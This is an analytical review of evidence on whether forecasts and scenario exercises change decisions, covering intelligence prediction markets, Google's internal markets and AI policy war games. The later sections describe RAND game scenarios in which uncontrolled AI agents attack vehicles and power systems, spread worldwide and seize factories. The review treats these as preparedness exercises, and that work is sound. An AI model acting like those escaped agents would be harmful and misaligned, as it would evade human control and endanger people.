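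The percentages are less informative than they look. Most of them come from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, so people were often proposing solutions rather than explaining a failure. Someone who said that a project needs a powerful sponsor could count as evidence that decision-makers lacked interest. The same category included people who thought the forecasts were about the wrong things, one of whom complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The 56 per cent figure therefore combines cases where officials ignored relevant information with cases where the information was irrelevant, and the two problems need different remedies.

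The researchers found their interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts and other interviewees' suggestions. They accept that the interviewees probably do not represent the profession, and that their shared view of what went wrong could be mistaken. All three researchers had published work with Philip Tetlock, whose methods were among those the agencies failed to adopt. Interviews are still a sensible way to start, because analysts choose their tools based on their beliefs about them.

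### Three attempts at crowd forecasting

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders think the event is about 60 per cent likely. The agencies used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. A later comparison found these forecasts more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

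One interviewee estimated that analysts cited the prediction market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for the market but later handed it back to IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mission, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Tetlock's Good Judgment Project produced better forecasts than the classified market but had even less effect on intelligence reports. Its participants stated probabilities directly instead of trading. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) puts the project's advantage at 25 to 30 per cent, a figure from an interview with Tetlock. The agencies circulated the project's training material, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to use such forecasts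 in a finished report.

Britain's intelligence analysts had a crowd forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. In June 2022 Ciocca and colleagues cited its success as a sign that governments could overcome the bureaucratic problems that had ended the American projects. It has since closed. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that the office responsible for standards of intelligence analysis ran it, and that the work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Neither the early praise nor the closure shows how accurate the forecasts were or whether any official acted on them. It was too soon in 2022 to treat the platform as proof that crowd forecasting could last in government.

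Google has had two internal prediction markets. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, by Schwarz, who founded the second, describes both. The first, Prophit, opened in April 2005. Over the next three years, about a fifth of Google's employees placed bets, competing for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Its questions covered more than 60 per cent of the company's quarterly objectives. The forecasts were well calibrated, although employees were too optimistic about Google and people who sat close together tended to bet alike.

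The Prophit market influenced at least one decision. Google had been trying to fill a senior post for six quarters, and traders thought it had very little chance of doing so on time. An executive joked at a company meeting about how unflattering the forecast was, and the leadership then "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire.

But the team had always meant Prophit to become a public product, and most online gambling was illegal in the United States. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft asked the federal regulator to allow prediction markets, but the financial crisis had turned politicians against deregulation. With no public launch in prospect, the project struggled to get engineers, and it ended in 2011. Bo Cowgill, one of its founders, later regretted that the team had treated the internal market as just a step towards a public one.

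Schwarz opened the second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had placed a bet and more than 1,000 were trading each month. He ran trials for one division after another, but few managers would commit resources. It took him almost three years to get official staff, and as of August 2024 a Google team was still working to make the market useful to senior managers.

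### Accurate forecasts without a user

The American market and Prophit were both reasonably accurate, so better forecasts would probably not have saved either. The American market had no permanent owner, and Prophit depended on a change in the law.

Advocates of forecasting sometimes overlook whether leaders will act on forecasts. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on the trillions of dollars that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost. He argues that improving forecasts of individual strategies by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions. That would be true only if leaders changed their strategies in response.

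Schwarz saw the gap between accuracy and use most clearly when he offered Gleangen, a prediction market, to the teams that forecast how many computers and how much power and land Google's data centres will need. An estimate that is too high can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and one that is too low can leave products short of capacity. Most managers accepted that the market would make their estimates more accurate, but they had little to gain from that. Hundreds of people worked with the estimates, and the managers' incentives were to make the process transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems. Google also used the process to help decide which of its businesses should get scarce capacity, and a market might have disrupted that.

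He had met a more direct obstacle at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, when he tried to start a prediction market on safety measures. A vice-president told him that the market would help spread information across the company that the vice-president's own division was trying to restrict.

### Rival diagnoses

Samotin and colleagues mostly blame incentives and a lack of senior support. They conclude that interest from policymakers matters most, because analysts would use the forecasts if their readers asked for them. One interviewee thought that putting a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would be enough to make other offices want the same. According to Ciocca and colleagues, research agencies fund a method until it works, but the offices that might use it want something more mature, so many projects end before they reach that stage. They add that some earlier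 projects had no clear intended user.

In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, replies to the interview study. He accepts that bureaucracy and ignorance slow down any new technology, but thinks forecasters emphasise these obstacles because it suits them. Leaders who are keen on the idea often ask him to help set up a market or tournament, and he nearly always advises against it.

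His main reason is that a fair contest needs questions with indisputable answers, and these are seldom the questions leaders care about most. Players can bet on whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, but a government wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Making the questions fairer for the players usually makes them less useful to the government. A contest that only answers questions also cannot warn anyone about a danger nobody thought to ask about.

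Story adds that an internal contest normally costs at least six figures, much of it for staff time to write questions and keep people interested. Because most people do not enjoy forecasting, a small organisation may not find enough players, though a company with 100,000 employees can. He recommends contests mainly for finding skilled forecasters and for subjects on which people have strong reasons to lie.

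This seems to explain many of the complaints in the interviews better than official stubbornness does. But it doesn't explain the data-centre case, where the question was exactly the one Google needed to answer. Organisers can also narrow the gap by breaking a broad worry into several questions. Story, who admits he is promoting his own work, proposes something similar for the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, where a panel of proven forecasters studies one big topic, chooses its own smaller questions and explains its reasoning.

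James Newport, a former Treasury official who now directs the Swift Centre, puts more weight on how advice passes through a ministry. His essay won a prize in a 2026 competition, and the organiser discusses it in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. Newport says senior officials or a minister's private office will probably send back a paper containing a raw percentage because it is too technical. He worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so a precise answer to a question someone else chose helps them little.

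Newport thinks probabilities are useful mainly because they reveal disagreement. Two advisers can both call an outcome "likely" and believe they agree, until one writes down 50 per cent and the other 90. A minister can then ask what each adviser knows. By comparison, Newport sees little value in making a forecast 2 per cent more accurate.

The competition's organiser, who helped build the forecasting platform Manifold, largely agrees, but replies that any platform needs a culture that values accuracy. That must be right, since a discussion between two badly informed advisers may improve nothing. Samotin and colleagues also cite research in which differences as small as 30 versus 35 per cent carried reliable information, and experiments in which such details affected the choices of national security professionals. Small differences can therefore matter to readers who see them, but Newport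 argues that ministers often don't see them.

American officials may be more receptive to numbers, or may only say that they are. Most of the experts whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to words. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most gave figures between 50 and 75 per cent. These appear to be the same 25 interviews that Samotin and colleagues used, because at least one quotation matches almost word for word. If so, more than half of this group also thought decision-makers had little interest in percentages, which suggests that officials' stated preferences are a poor guide to whether they will use a forecast.

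### The water managers' answer

Research on water management gives another reason to be careful with the explanations people give for not using forecasts. *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) examined why water managers in California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington, DC, area were reluctant to use seasonal climate forecasts. The managers usually said that the forecasts were unreliable, but they could seldom show that they knew how well the forecasts had performed, or say consistently how reliable a forecast would have to be before they used it.

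Rayner and colleagues traced the managers' reluctance to use forecasts to their institutions. Water agencies were conservative and had traditionally relied on large structures such as dams, and regulations limited what they could change. The forecasts also covered areas and periods that didn't match the managers' decisions. The researchers concluded that wider use would depend on building forecasts into existing routines and professional codes, and on giving managers a reason to innovate.

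The water managers did not know the forecasts' record, but knowing it would not have changed their dams, rules or incentives. If intelligence analysts are similarly constrained, telling them about a platform's record may achieve less than one might expect given that 48 per cent mentioned a lack of knowledge.

### Whether funders should stop paying

Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that funding forecasting is a mistake. He estimates that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have spent nearly $100 million on it. He knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas charities that distribute malaria nets can point to lives saved. He thinks forecasting survives because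 people in the movement enjoy it.

The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had already pulled back when he wrote in April 2026. It announced in February that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

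One reply, *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, concedes that spending tens of millions of dollars more on forecasting would probably bring little return. It defends the early grants to platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which tens of thousands of people now consult, and compares them to funding Wikipedia rather than a team of encyclopedia writers. It puts Coefficient Giving's total forecasting funding at about $50 million over nearly a decade, or a little more than $5 million a year. Wide readership is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the forecasts improved anyone's decisions.

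Another commenter said he had used market odds on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating an events venue and to plan its emergency supplies. A third objected that such odds are probably too low, because nobody expects to collect winnings if the world ends. Abramovitch found the example interesting but did not change his mind.

In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replies that much of forecasting's effect is confidential. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security officials, but he can share few details. He suggests judging forecasting against think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure, and acknowledges that forecasting has had far less impact than he hoped.

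Confidential influence is plausible, because companies and security officials rarely explain their decisions. But outsiders cannot check it, and the institute depends on funders who want to hear about such influence. A funder could ask an independent reviewer to read the private evidence and report whether any decision changed. Newport would instead redirect the money to forecasting workshops. He says that the Bank of England and a government team responsible for training 50,000 officials wanted them, but that he could not find the funds while donors kept paying for platforms and research. He would benefit from this change, but it would at least serve people who have asked for help.

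### The evidence on AI

Most of this evidence concerns geopolitics or business, and direct evidence about AI forecasts is scarcer. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues state that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. They cite no study for this in their summary. They also advise agencies to prepare for AI scenarios, including ones in which AGI arrives very soon, as they would prepare for an attack or a war over Taiwan. This suggests they think agencies do too little of this planning now, though that would be a judgement rather than a measurement.

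The best-documented AI case is again at Google, where Schwarz worked with the leaders of the main language-model teams in 2022 to set up a forecasting contest with prizes. Employees bet on technical milestones and on when Google would add language models to its products. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's senior managers much more than it surprised the employees who worked closely with such models, so people at the company already had knowledge that its leaders needed.

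The contest had not passed that knowledge on because employees were asked about the wrong company. They had forecast whether Google would put a language model into Gmail by spring 2023, while executives would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would put one into Outlook. Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are easier to use, because they don't threaten any manager's project and nobody inside the company has to release restricted data to settle them. A government deciding on a testing institute could likewise ask what developers will do before it asks its own officials whether the institute will open on time.

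AI companies have sometimes sought forecasts. According to *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, Google DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre, and OpenAI hired forecasters while preparing GPT-4. The private discussions were presumably valuable, according to the post, but outsiders can learn little from the published numbers without the reasoning behind them. An Anthropic employee also announced in 2024 that the company had started an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". These examples show demand for forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts changed any company's decisions.

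The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive gives one example of forecasts helping a funder, which outsiders can partly check. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and those benchmarks explained little of their disagreement about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public explanation. The forecasts seem to have helped the funder see what it still needed to measure, a more modest use than predicting what will happen.

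Forecasts that do influence decisions may not improve them. One reader replied to the chief executive that AI companies' scaling policies are poor, and that forecasters who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent might have made them worse. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists roughly agree. Their agreement reduces the worry about one group's unusual views, but both groups could still be wrong.

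The American intelligence market had a good record that analysts ignored, but experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and the institute's chief executive says their accuracy has disappointed him. Persuading officials to rely on AI forecasts could therefore make some decisions worse. Most of the evidence that AI scenarios are used comes from their producers, such as the British Government Office for Science, which says departments have used its set widely.

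### Remedies and their tests

A government could require analysts to use the forecasts. In the American interviews, 60 per cent supported making analysts mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Ciocca and colleagues favour a milder rule, under which analysts need not use a forecast but should explain why if they disagree with it. The milder rule seems better, because analysts would give their reasoning where the reader can learn most from it. Someone would still have to notice when an analyst left out a contrary forecast.

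Forecasting also needs an institution to host it. Ten interviewees suggested the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight suggested the National Intelligence Council, which is part of that office. One named the council's Strategic Futures Group. These suggestions have looked less promising since Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, closed that group in 2025. A sponsor can give a project money and attention, but the project may lose both when the sponsor leaves.

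Some organisers now begin with the people who will use the answers. Adam Siegel, whose company supplied software for the American market, described two examples to Ingber. In Sweden, citizens use a site called Glimt to forecast answers to questions from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine uses some of the results in its analysis of public information. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, holds workshops with government bodies about a strategic problem, such as NATO's future on its eastern flank. The participants choose signs to watch for, and these become forecasting questions. This approach addresses Story's objection more directly than a better scoring system would, but Siegel sells such systems, and he doesn't describe any decision that changed as a result.

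Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to choices through conditional questions. Suppose a testing institute would cost £100 million and an AI disaster would cost £1 billion. Forecasters put the chance of the disaster at 30 per cent without the institute and 15 per cent with it. The institute would then prevent £150 million of expected harm and be worth building. If they thought it would lower the chance only to 25 per cent, it would prevent £50 million, less than it cost. A minister given only the 30 per cent forecast, which is the same in both cases, could not tell whether to build the institute.

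A conditional forecast can be accurate without showing that the policy would cause the result, so forecasters also need to explain how it would do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that decision-makers often find conditional forecasts about policy most helpful, but he lists fitting them to decision-makers' needs among the field's unsolved problems. Sarma and colleagues expect that agencies will need direction from senior officials to make this a habit.

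AI systems may soon make it cheap to ask many such questions. The chief executive expects the cost of a good forecast to fall more than a hundredfold, and officials could give these systems confidential documents that they would never show to a crowd. Cheaper forecasts would address Story's point about expense but would not give a manager a reason to care about accuracy. A minister's office could also send back a percentage from an AI system as easily as one from a person.

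None of these remedies has been shown to work in the most important test, a comparison of similar decisions made with and without the forecasts. The experiments that Samotin and colleagues cite show that precise probabilities can change what professionals choose, but not that their real decisions turn out better. An agency could run a useful trial by adding conditional forecasts to a random half of comparable briefing papers and recording whether the advice changed. It could do this for grants or procurement, where there are many similar decisions, but would struggle to do it for something as rare as founding a national institute.

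### When ignoring a forecast is reasonable

Officials have no reason to use a forecast that cannot change their decision. One of the American interviewees argued that most important foreign policy decisions do not depend on whether an outcome is 20 or 40 per cent likely. That is often true, but the difference matters when the threshold for acting lies between the two figures.

Preparation can also make a forecast less necessary. A water manager with a large reservoir can cope with a wet or a dry season and may lose little by ignoring the prediction. Similarly, a government may lose little by ignoring a forecast about AI if its policy would work under a wide range of outcomes.

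Officials can also reasonably reject a forecast because its source is weak. A forecaster's good record on elections is limited evidence that they can forecast AI in 2035. People with an interest in the outcome may try to distort the forecasts on a public platform, as Siegel believes Russia is doing with Glimt. An official with such doubts should be able to say what record or safeguard would satisfy her, which the water managers could seldom do.

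## What scenario exercises change in judgement and preparation

An official who distrusts forecasts can still take part in a scenario exercise, because she can discuss what she would do in a given future without accepting any estimate of how likely it is. Suppose the minister deciding on a testing institute plays a game in which a dangerous model spreads before anyone has tested it. She may leave thinking this is more likely than she had assumed, which is a change in belief. If she then tells her officials to arrange an emergency contact at each developer, the exercise has also changed a plan. It improves the outcome only if the contact helps in a real incident. Most studies measure only changes in belief, which researchers can record with a questionnaire on the same day.

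### Experiments on confidence and choice

Supporters of scenario planning often recommend it to reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this in two experiments. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast to show how sure they were. After using scenarios, they widened the ranges. This is an improvement if the true values had been falling outside the original ranges too often, but it makes the forecasts less useful if those ranges were already about right.

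Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found, contrary to Schoemaker, that psychology undergraduates who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group in their long-range forecasts of things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students were more familiar with their subjects. Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment had the better design, but its result may not apply to planners, who usually know more about their decisions than undergraduates know about topics like these.

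*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment that examined the choices of 252 graduate management students instead of their confidence. It measured, among other things, framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A minister shows this bias if she approves a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but rejects one that misses 10 per cent. Scenario planning reduced the bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the result on decision quality shows only that they thought they had decided better.

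*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a study of how people behaved in a business simulation where they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who analysed several scenarios were better at switching, apparently because they came to believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on their earlier performance. In real life, switching is only sometimes the better choice, so an exercise that makes people readier to abandon a failing policy might also make them readier to abandon a sound one.

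### Why the probabilities can exceed 100 per cent

Scenarios can also distort probability estimates. Philip Tetlock found that when political experts broke possible futures into more detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave could total more than 100 per cent. Each scenario makes one future easier to imagine, so people raise its probability without lowering the others by the same amount.

Suppose an adviser gives fast AI progress a 15 per cent chance and slow progress 85 per cent. He advises against building the testing institute in the earlier example, which was worth building only if the chance of fast progress was above 20 per cent. A scenario writer then asks him about three kinds of fast progress, driven mainly by more computing power, by AI systems that do research, or by a new training method. He gives them 10, 9 and 6 per cent. Each figure seems reasonable, but they add up to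 25 per cent, which brings the total with slow progress to 110 per cent. If he scales all the figures down to total 100 per cent, fast progress gets 25 ÷ 110, or about 23 per cent. He now advises building the institute, though he has learned nothing new about AI.

Schoemaker thinks the psychological benefit of scenario planning comes from using one bias to counteract another. People tend to find detailed stories more believable than they should, which can offset their overconfidence in the future they already expect. Detailed scenarios might have helped the forecasters who gave AI almost no chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. But the size of the effect depends on the number and vividness of the scenarios, and there is no reason to expect it to match the original error.

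Planners who want probabilities can reduce the problem by asking for the probability of fast progress before dividing it into scenarios, and by making the scenarios' probabilities add up to that figure. They could also divide slow progress into the same number of scenarios.

### A field test with transport planners

The experiments so far used students or a simulated business, but Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising on real investments. American transport agencies held three workshops to help decide which roads, ports and railways to pay for over the next 30 years. The experts included company executives and government planners. They judged each investment before seeing any scenario, again after spending a morning on one scenario, and a third time after hearing how other groups had judged the same investments in different scenarios.

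Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55 per cent of judgements changed at a state transport department and 69 per cent at an ocean port. A change could mean a different recommendation or only a different level of confidence. Average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, so the exercise neither reduced nor increased overconfidence there overall.

After a single scenario, experts tended to change their judgements to suit it. When a group at the port found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When a group found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been completely certain changed their judgements about half as often as the rest of the group, so scenario exercises may have the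 least effect on the people who most need to reconsider.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, was about flexibility. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose between four strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

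None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies were using them for actual planning. People who fill in the same long questionnaire twice will change some answers anyway, so the figures of 55 and 69 per cent probably overstate the effect. Chance is less likely to explain the shift towards investments that suited the scenario, but the experts whose answers shifted had also voted on which investments were useful. The statistical test for flexibility treated 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The study ended with the workshops and did not establish whether any agency built something different.

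The most important finding for AI planning is probably the effect of a single scenario. An official who takes part only in an exercise about escaped AI agents is likely to favour measures against them afterwards, whether or not those measures would help in other futures.

### Companies and the Coast Guard

Evidence about company results is weaker because nobody can randomly assign companies to years of scenario planning. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But strong companies may be more likely to practise it, as Phadnis and colleagues note. Rohrbeck and Kum's later study of foresight and company performance has a similar limit, since good managers may both look further ahead and earn higher profits for other reasons.

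Case histories can at least connect a scenario to a plan. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The scenario was a future of deregulated, global markets, very different from the company's situation in 2001. The article calls such examples anecdotal, and UPS might have made the investment anyway.

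The US Coast Guard has the best-known long-running scenario programme in an American agency. It began in 1998 as Long View and became Evergreen in 2003 (CNAS, 2022). Scoblic (2021), who studied the programme in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, argues that officials concentrate on the present partly because the distant future is too uncertain to work with, and that repeated exercises led Coast Guard leaders to think about the future more by giving them a way to think about that uncertainty. He also reports that the exercises influenced short-term action, and that even sceptics thought they had some value for their modest cost.

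A RAND centre that examined the service in 2020 found, less favourably, that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning generally had no obvious connection to any structured foresight, according to CNAS, which quotes the finding. Both findings could be right if the exercises changed how officers thought but nobody wrote the results into the planning process. Such influence is hard to trace and may disappear when those officers retire. The Coast Guard partly avoids this loss because the programme runs in four-year cycles, as described on its news site, MyCG, so new people keep taking part.

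The Coast Guard's Evergreen programme has outlasted some of its better-known counterparts. In *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*, Shapiro (2025) announced new Evergreen reports on subjects including space and Antarctica in August 2025. That same month, Tulsi Gabbard closed the intelligence agencies' Strategic Futures Group, whose *Global Trends* reports Scoblic says had little direct effect on policy. This comparison suggests that putting future decision-makers through exercises may be better than sending them a finished report, but it rests on two programmes in very different agencies.

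### How RAND's AI games run

RAND's Infinite Potential games are short scenario exercises about AI. Each game lasts two hours and typically has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a game about losing control of AI. Players act as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

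In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who question her and discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The players decide what to do next and review their first recommendations. Notetakers record which questions the players could not answer, which capabilities they wanted and which response plans they thought somebody should have written. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs.

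Girven, who works on the games at RAND, says their aim is preparedness, not prediction. In 2026 RAND published further reports, including *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila.

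| Subject | Crisis | Players | Gaps that players noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, four games | AI agents attack physical systems and spread | Current and former American officials, policy analysts | No fast way to identify the attacker or shut down selected machines |
| Economic disruption, 26 games | AI displaces workers and a few companies gain great power | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts | Unemployment support and retraining are too slow, and tax revenue falls with employment |
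| Societal conflict, seven games | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Former officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers | Attribution is slow, and federal and state officials communicate poorly |
| Europe, three exercises | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France | No agreed definition of a crisis, and no independent way to assess the model |

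Adding up the games in different reports may count some of them twice. For example, the economic report and another RAND report, on 26 games across five scenarios, both include a game called Business and Civil Society. A separate RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or set there.

Players in the loss-of-control games disagreed about what to do mainly because they disagreed about who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese military move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They could hardly do both, but they found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These measures come close to a robust policy, and the players found them without assigning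 any probabilities.

In the European exercises, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. Their government had publicly backed and funded the company whose model the criminals were using, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. They also had to rely on the company's own account of the risks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost what influence it had. Shamir and colleagues report that participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, and came to want thresholds agreed beforehand. A testing institute could answer the officials' questions about the first model, but they would still need another plan for the second.

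The economic report recommends emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses pass a set level, an unusually specific proposal to come from a game. The warning about tax revenue resembles what happens in the British scenario Transformation Economy, but this only weakly supports the warning because both sets of designers assumed that AI could displace workers on a large scale.

Some statements in the reports go beyond what players could know. The societal conflict report says players found that hostile propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. The propaganda's success was written into the scenario, so the players could only suggest a reason for it. Checking their explanation would require a test on real audiences.

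### Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project

Players in a RAND game receive the same second turn whatever they recommend in the first, but players in Intelligence Rising create much of the story themselves. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing this longer game in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies. It doesn't know what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep some of its own choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

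Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it internally. As the most advanced AI came within reach, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate, and a pause before the most advanced systems often helped.

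These patterns are useful for raising questions, such as whether a testing institute could protect the models that companies lend it, but they are much weaker as evidence about what governments would do. The three facilitators who supplied the observations helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. A facilitator who thinks coordination is necessary for safety may unintentionally give better endings to players who coordinate. Only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form, so much of the evidence comes from memory.

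Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that large changes in players' beliefs are possible. Players usually worried first about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later about catastrophic risks. But the game's technologies advance towards extremely powerful AI, so players would have to discuss such risks whether or not they believed in them. The researchers describe these observations as the facilitators' impressions and say a separate study would examine them using surveys and interviews.

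The facilitators changed their minds too, becoming much more worried that an AI race could lead to war and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected other countries' autonomy. The exercise did change their views, but they formed the new ones partly by watching outcomes they had helped decide, so the change is not independent evidence that the new views are more accurate.

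The game's designers made AI progress faster than their median estimates to show players that progress might surprise them. They later found that the faster pace was closer than those estimates to what had happened by 2024. The game was less accurate about who would lead, because it focused on large companies and treated start-ups mainly as outside shocks.

The AI Futures Project used its exercises to help write *AI 2027*. The exercises gave the writers other people's ideas about how governments, companies and rivals might react, which a lone author could easily miss. RAND's games instead produce lists of needs. Neither use shows that a player's choice predicts what an official would do in office.

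### What the AI games can show

A game can show that experienced people do not know whom to call, what they could switch off or how they would recognise a crisis. This is valuable even if the crisis is unlikely, because a single failure to answer such a question exposes the gap. But the players' answers cannot show how common the gap is across government, or whether it is the most important one.

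In RAND's four loss-of-control games, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials. RAND looked for people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and followed recommendations from those it had invited. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. People who think AI is mostly hype are less likely to take part in such games, though they may hold many of the posts that matter in a crisis.

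Designers also influence the answers by choosing the crisis. Players facing robots that had escaped control wanted ways to shut machines down. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) presented a biological danger, and the proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning. Both may be good ideas, but the games cannot show which to fund first. RAND tries to learn which capabilities players wish they had, but players give up nothing by asking for more. The transport workshops handled this better by giving each expert 100 points to divide among the investments, so that supporting one meant giving less to another. RAND could do the same with the capabilities its players request.

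Players' existing beliefs also carry over into their recommendations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has reached AGI. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The report explains the disagreement well but contains no sign that two hours of discussion reduced it.

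None of these accounts names a government plan that changed because of an AI game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says its AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and others, but gives no example of a policymaker who was better prepared afterwards. Changes may have happened privately, particularly where serving officials took part. The clearest documented use of AI exercises is their contribution to the scenario *AI 2027*.

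Following up would cost much less than running the games. RAND Europe could ask the German, Dutch and French officials a year later whether their governments had agreed on a crisis threshold, assigned someone to apply it and tested whether it worked. To test whether the game itself made a difference, it could randomly assign half of a future group to play and the other half to spend two hours on a written briefing about the same crisis. Some months later, both halves would work through a different crisis scenario, and judges who did not know which officials had played would assess their responses.

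## When those who carry out a plan control only some of the scenarios

The officials who played RAND Europe's games could persuade their governments to agree on a threshold for an AI crisis, but those governments would still have little power over a model that a foreign company trains and runs abroad. A plan assigns an action to each scenario, but its executor, the body that has to carry it out, may have the authority to take that action in only some scenarios. Authority here means both the legal power and the practical means to act.

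Limited control over the scenarios seldom troubled the companies that made scenario planning popular. Shell's planners could treat oil prices and foreign governments as given, because their job was to choose Shell's response, and Shell could cut the cost of its own platform in any future. Nobody is in that position with advanced AI, because whether a dangerous model spreads depends on decisions by several companies and at least two governments.

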